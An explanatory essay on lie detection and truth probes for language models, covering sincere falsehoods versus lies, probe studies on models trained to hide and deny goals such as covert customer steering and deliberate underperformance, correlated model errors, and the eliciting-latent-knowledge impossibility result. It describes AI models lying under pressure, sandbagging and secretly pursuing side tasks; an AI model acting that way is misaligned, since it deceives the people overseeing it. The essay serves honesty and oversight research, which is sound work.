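Kansas voters rejected the 2022 amendment on abortion. A model can judge the result correctly or incorrectly, and it can state its judgement or the opposite:

| The model judges that the amendment | The model says that it | Kind of statement | A perfect lie detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| failed | failed | Sincere truth | passes it |
| failed | passed | Lie | flags it |
| passed | passed | Sincere falsehood | passes it |
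| passed | failed | Insincere truth | flags it |

The detector does not flag a sincere falsehood, because the model is saying what it judges true. It does flag an insincere truth, where the model tries to mislead but says something true because its own judgement is mistaken. Treating flagged statements as false and all others as true would therefore be wrong in both cases.

Tests of honesty can have the same flaw. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, argue that many of them measure accuracy instead. Their test scores the two separately, using models' answers. Among models from early 2025, larger ones were more accurate but no more honest, and many leading models lied under pressure.

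### The same denial from two models

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained probes to detect what they call knowing falsehoods, which are statements that a model believes to be false, even if they are true. In most of the 163,016 conversations in their dataset, the text itself shows whether the model contradicts something it has evidence for, such as the output of a tool it has just used. They then tested the probes on cases where the text doesn't show this.

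One test used eight versions of Qwen3.6-27B, each trained to pursue a hidden goal and to deny having it. In one comparison, two models denied the same goal, which only one of them had. A probe distinguished the lie from the honest denial with an AUROC of 0.995. Another comparison was between each model's denials of its own goal and its denials of goals it did not have. The AUROC was between 0.90 and 1.00 for five models, and 0.83, 0.81 and 0.63 for the other three.

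One of these models steers business customers towards a fictional company, Bird Labs, but behaves normally with customers on a free plan. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 2% of honest denials, the probe caught 94% of the model's false denials of this goal to business customers. It flagged 2% of the same denials to free-plan customers. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model does not believe it has the goal in its free-plan role. If so, the probe correctly left those denials unflagged, although they are false as descriptions of the model as a whole.

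Another test used multiple-choice questions that a model had answered with the same letter in all ten attempts. The researchers added a hint that sometimes made the model switch, and when it did, they counted the new answer as deceptive. This label depends on the model's usual answer rather than the correct one, so it suits a test of lie detection. The best probes were nearly perfect on all but the smallest models.

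A third test used politically sensitive questions that models developed in China often answer falsely. Another model labelled the false answers "deceptive". The probes' AUROC was at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest. But an answer that repeated a false official account would have received that label even if the model believed it, so this test alone can't show that the probes detect lies rather than falsehoods.

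Questioning the model sometimes worked as well as reading its activations. The researchers also asked each model whether it had answered truthfully, and compared the probabilities it gave to admitting and denying a lie. On the hidden goals, this measure had a median AUROC of 0.91, the same as their most complex probe.

Seven of the eight models with hidden goals came from an earlier study, *Did you lie?*, in which detectors did much worse. Its best probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.81 on lies requested by a prompt, but only 0.65 on lies learned in training. Balanced accuracy is the average of the detector's success rates on lies and on honest statements, so guessing scores 0.5. Part of the difference between the studies comes from the measure, since AUROC, unlike balanced accuracy, does not depend on choosing a good threshold. But the earlier probe's AUROC on the trained lies was also lower,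 at 0.75.

### A reading as testimony

A reading of a model's internal judgement can serve as fallible evidence when checking facts. The strength of that evidence depends on how often the model's judgement is right about claims of that kind and on how common false claims are.

Suppose a probe perfectly reads a model's judgement, which is correct for 95% of true claims and 95% of false claims. If 100 of 2,000 claims are false, the model judges 95 of them to be false, but it also judges 95 of the 1,900 true claims to be false. Only half of the 190 claims it judges false are actually false.

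We can calculate this for any mixture of claims by using odds:

odds that a claim marked "false" is false = prior odds × (share of false claims marked "false" / share of true claims marked "false")

In the example, the prior odds that a claim is false are 1 to 19 and the ratio is 0.95/0.05 = 19, so the odds become 1 to 1. If half of all the claims were false, the same reading would give odds of 19 to 1, or a probability of 95%. If the probe in the original example also misread one judgement in twenty at random, only about a third of the claims marked "false" would be false.

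Claims marked "true" are much more reliable in this example, since 1,805 of those 1,810 are true (99.7%). But 95% of all the claims were true to begin with, so the reading added less.

The same problem arises when lies are rare. Suppose 10 out of 10,000 denials are lies, and a detector catches 94% of lies and wrongly flags 2% of honest denials, as the probe did for Bird Labs. It will flag about 9 lies and 200 honest denials, so fewer than one in twenty flagged denials will be lies. Hollinsworth and colleagues acknowledge that false alarms may be a problem in practice.

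### From easy facts to disputed ones

Researchers can measure how often a model's judgement is right only on claims whose truth they already know. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that this excludes most of philosophy and economics, future events and unsettled science. For example, a test set can't include the claim that most people gain nothing from multivitamins, although people would like to know whether a model judges it true.

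A model may be much less accurate on disputed claims than on settled ones, because its training text contains less evidence about disputed claims or conflicting evidence. Suppose it is right about 95% of 900 settled claims but only 60% of 100 disputed ones. Its overall accuracy is 91.5%, which hides the difference. A reading of "false" multiplies the odds of falsehood by 0.95/0.05 = 19 on a settled claim, but by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 on a disputed one.

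The probe may also track the model's judgement less faithfully on hard claims. Poulis and colleagues found poor transfer from simple facts to counting with all five prompt formats they tried. A low score on hard claims can therefore come from the model, the probe or both, and a user who knows only the score on easy claims will not anticipate either problem.

A model with no information about a claim may represent it as neither true nor false, but an ordinary probe can only classify it as one or the other. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a probe with a third category for such claims. The researchers tested it on artificial statements that stand in for what a model doesn't know, and caution that real gaps in knowledge may look different.

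Internal readings can also be unreliable on widely known subjects. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) concludes that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling stored knowledge, and are a poor guide to whether the result is true. Detectors worked well on wrong answers that had little connection with the question, but badly on those that came from the same process of recall as correct answers. Errors of this second kind were more common on popular subjects. The researchers recommend combining internal readings with outside sources.

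### Errors that a model repeats

Asking a model the same question many times can expose an unstable answer, but a model can also give the same wrong answer every time. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) took a model's preferred answer to each question and then sampled 15 more answers with some randomness. They called a wrong preferred answer a self-consistent error if all 16 answers had the same meaning, and an inconsistent error otherwise.

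Among nine Qwen and Llama models with between 1 and 72 billion parameters, the larger ones made far fewer inconsistent errors on science and trivia questions. The number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly, so these made up a larger share of the larger models' mistakes.

The researchers then tested four kinds of detector on four models with up to 14 billion parameters. The first uses the probability the model gave the words of its answer. The second asks the model whether its answer is true. The third samples ten answers and measures how much their meanings differ. The fourth is a probe trained on the activations for right and wrong answers. The table shows AUROCs averaged over the four models and both sets of questions, with each probe tested on the set it was not trained on.

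| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Asking the model | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Differences between samples | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Probe that also reads a second model | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The detector based on differences between samples was bound to fail, because the researchers had selected errors for which the samples agreed. The probe's decline is more informative, because they did not use activations to select the errors. It may mean that the models often represented these wrong answers much like right ones, or that the probe missed a difference between them.

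To use a second model, Tan and colleagues gave it the question and the first model's answer, then trained another probe on its activations. They combined the two probes' scores:

combined score = (1 − λ) × score from the first model + λ × score from the second model

The weight λ, between 0 and 1, was chosen because it worked best on a separate set of answers. With this weight, the average AUROC for self-consistent errors rose from 0.75 to 0.83.

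A separate comparison tested four second models on the science answers of Qwen2.5 7B. The first model's probe alone scored 0.83 on its self-consistent errors. Adding Llama 3.2 3B raised this to 0.85, and adding Llama 3.1 70B raised it to 0.88. With Qwen2.5 72B, the best λ was 1, so the combined score did not use the first model's activations at all. At least in that case, the improvement came from the second model's activations, and a more faithful reading of the first model would not have produced it.

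### When several models agree

A second model helps only when its mistakes differ from the first model's. Tan and colleagues took questions on which Qwen2.5 14B consistently gave the same wrong answer, and found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of them. But models trained on similar text may learn the same myths and copied errors, and other studies have found much more agreement between models' errors.

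In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of the 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found substantial agreement between models when both were wrong, especially when both were generally accurate.

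These results are compatible with the 9.6%. That figure includes questions that the larger Llama model answered correctly, while the other two studies counted agreement only among wrong answers. Multiple-choice questions also offer few wrong answers, so some agreement is likely by chance.

The effect on fact checking can be large. The table extends the earlier example, in which 5% of claims are false, by adding a second model that is also right 95% of the time. It shows how likely a claim is to be false if both models mark it false.

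| When one model is wrong, the other is also wrong | Probability that the claim is false |
|---|---|
| 5% of the time (independent errors) | 95% |
| 50% of the time | 66% |
| Always | 50% |

If the two models always make the same mistakes, the second adds no evidence about whether a claim is true. The same applies to two probes that read the same judgement in one model. Their agreement is evidence that they have read it correctly, but the judgement may still be wrong.

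Language models also tend to make similar errors when they forecast. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, while correlations between human forecasters' errors are usually between 0.1 and 0.3. If the three models' errors have the same variance, averaging their forecasts reduces that variance by only about 15%, compared with 67% for three forecasters whose errors are independent.

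### Eliciting latent knowledge

A reliable reading would be most valuable where people cannot check the answer themselves. In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu introduced the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which is how to train a capable AI system to report its beliefs honestly, even about things its developers cannot observe. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a drone that sends its camera and laser measurements to a human operator. The operator can't interpret the laser measurements, so the drone may have a much better idea of what is in front of it than the operator does.

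Friedl and colleagues call an answer truthful if it is true, and honest if the system considers it the most likely answer. Developers usually can't see which answer that is, so they reward the system for matching the best guess of an evaluator, such as a human expert.

Rewarding a system for matching an evaluator favours dishonesty if the evaluator makes predictable mistakes during training. Suppose a system is 90% confident that a program has a bug, but 80% confident that a human reviewer will miss it. If the reward is 1 for matching the reviewer and 0 otherwise, answering "correct" earns 0.8 on average and answering "faulty" earns 0.2. Friedl and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, every system that maximises its reward will give the evaluator's answer where it differs from what the system believes. They call such a system an evaluation simulator.

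Random mistakes do less damage. If the reviewer is unpredictably wrong about 10% of programs, the honest answer, "faulty", earns 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 on average.

Their impossibility theorem covers a more favourable case, in which the evaluator makes no mistakes during training. It assumes that:

- the reward depends only on things the developers can observe, such as the system's answers, and not on its beliefs;
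- the evaluator would make mistakes in some situation outside training;
- training is indifferent between systems that perform equally well, so it may produce any of them.

Suppose reviewers grade only short programs and always grade them correctly. An honest system and an evaluation simulator then give the same answers and earn the same rewards. They differ only later, perhaps on a long program with a bug that a reviewer would miss. Training may produce either system, so it cannot guarantee an honest one.

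The theorem does not establish how likely a system is to be dishonest. If training tended to produce honest systems, for example because honesty was simpler to learn, the assumption of indifference would fail. But developers would need evidence of this tendency beyond the rewards. The theorem also assumes that the system and its developers divide the world into the same variables, so it does not cover the further difficulty of a system whose concepts have no human equivalent.

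A reading of a model's internal judgement can help show whether the model is honest, but not whether it is right, because a system can report its beliefs perfectly and still be mistaken. Friedl and colleagues compare two football referees who both announce what they believe and are wrong. One trusts assistants who are right 99% of the time and repeats one of their rare errors. The other ignores a correct report because he wrongly believes that his assistants have taken bribes. Under Friedl and colleagues' definition, a solution to the problem of eliciting latent knowledge must produce a system that is capable as well as honest. This requirement rules out the second referee, who misunderstood his situation, but not the first, whose assistants misinformed him.

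Friedl and colleagues also prove that a system's honest answers are true when it is capable enough and has observed enough to determine the answer. Current models often don't meet these conditions, for example when asked about events after their training cutoff.

### What access to internal states could add

The theorem applies to training that depends only on behaviour, so it does not rule out methods that use a model's internal states. If developers could see that a model judged the long program faulty while calling it correct, they would know it was being dishonest, even if they could not find the bug. Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability methods to provide feedback in training, but they have not tested this.

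A probe trained on the reviewers' labels has the same difficulty as the training it is meant to replace. On short programs, the model's own judgement and its prediction of the reviewer's judgement always agree, so the labels don't reveal which one the probe has found. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) makes a similar point about models that are told what to answer. If researchers fit a probe only on cases in which the model complies, the labels don't distinguish the truth from the prescribed answer, so the researchers need test cases in which the two differ.

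Even a perfect probe cannot supply evidence that the model lacks. Hollinsworth and colleagues note that their probes can only be as accurate as the model's own beliefs, and this limit also applies to questions about the model itself. Their probes did worst on a model trained to underperform in mathematics, with an AUROC of 0.63. This rose to 0.93 when the context included an example of the model underperforming, which suggests that the model had not previously represented itself as having the goal of underperforming. *Did you lie?* points out that even an honest model can have a harmful goal without being aware enough of it to report it.

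Readings are more likely to reveal facts about what a model has just done, because its context usually contains a record of its actions. Hollinsworth and colleagues had AI agents complete an assigned task while secretly pursuing another. After each step, they inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" along with a denial, and read the agent's activations. On Qwen3.5-397B, with a false alarm rate of 1%, their best probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the suspicious steps than another model that read only the agent's actions. The agent's judgement about its own recent actions is probably correct, so detecting a lie about them also helps to establish what happened.

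### Checks for each use

Someone who wants to detect lies needs evidence that the probe reads the model's own judgement, especially when that judgement is false. Implanting false facts in the model can provide this evidence. If a model really believes that the Kansas amendment passed, when in fact it failed, a good lie detector should accept the statement "the amendment passed" and flag "the amendment failed" as a lie. A detector that does the opposite is tracking the truth instead of the model's judgement.

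This test requires independent evidence that the model believes the implanted claim. *Did you lie?* calls this circular, because showing what a model believes is already a form of lie detection. The study looked for the hidden belief in the model's written reasoning, which gave an advantage to a detector that also read the reasoning. It concludes that current detectors might contribute to a broader audit but cannot justify high confidence that a model lacks a particular belief.

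The probe should also pass tests in which belief differs from other properties the probe might measure. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that truth probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is. Researchers can then intervene on the state that the probe reads to see whether the model uses it. Because readings can reverse during a conversation, researchers should take them in the context where the model makes the statement.

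A probe's threshold needs to be checked separately from how well the probe ranks statements. Sturgeon and colleagues found that putting statements into a chat format shifted a probe's readings but did not change the direction that separated true from false. A probe could therefore rank statements correctly in the new format while its old threshold misclassified many of them. *Did you lie?* also reports an error in how an earlier study set its threshold. After the correction, the share of lies the probe caught at a 1% false alarm rate fell from at least 96% to 73%.

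For fact checking, users should measure the accuracy of the model's judgement separately for true and false claims, in the domain where they plan to use it. If 5% of claims are false, a random sample of 200 contains only about 10 false ones, and a single mistake changes the accuracy on false claims by about 10 percentage points, so users would need to add more claims already known to be false. Asking the model related questions can reveal conflicting judgements, but users need outside evidence to tell which of them is wrong.

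Users should check against outside sources all the claims the model marks "false" and a random sample of those it marks "true". In the example of 2,000 claims, checking all 190 marked "false" would find 95 of the 100 false claims. The other 5 are among the 1,810 marked "true", and a random sample of 100 of these would probably contain none. But if the model had learned a widespread error and 10% of the claims it marked "true" were false, the sample would contain about 10 false claims, and users would know not to rely on the model in that domain.
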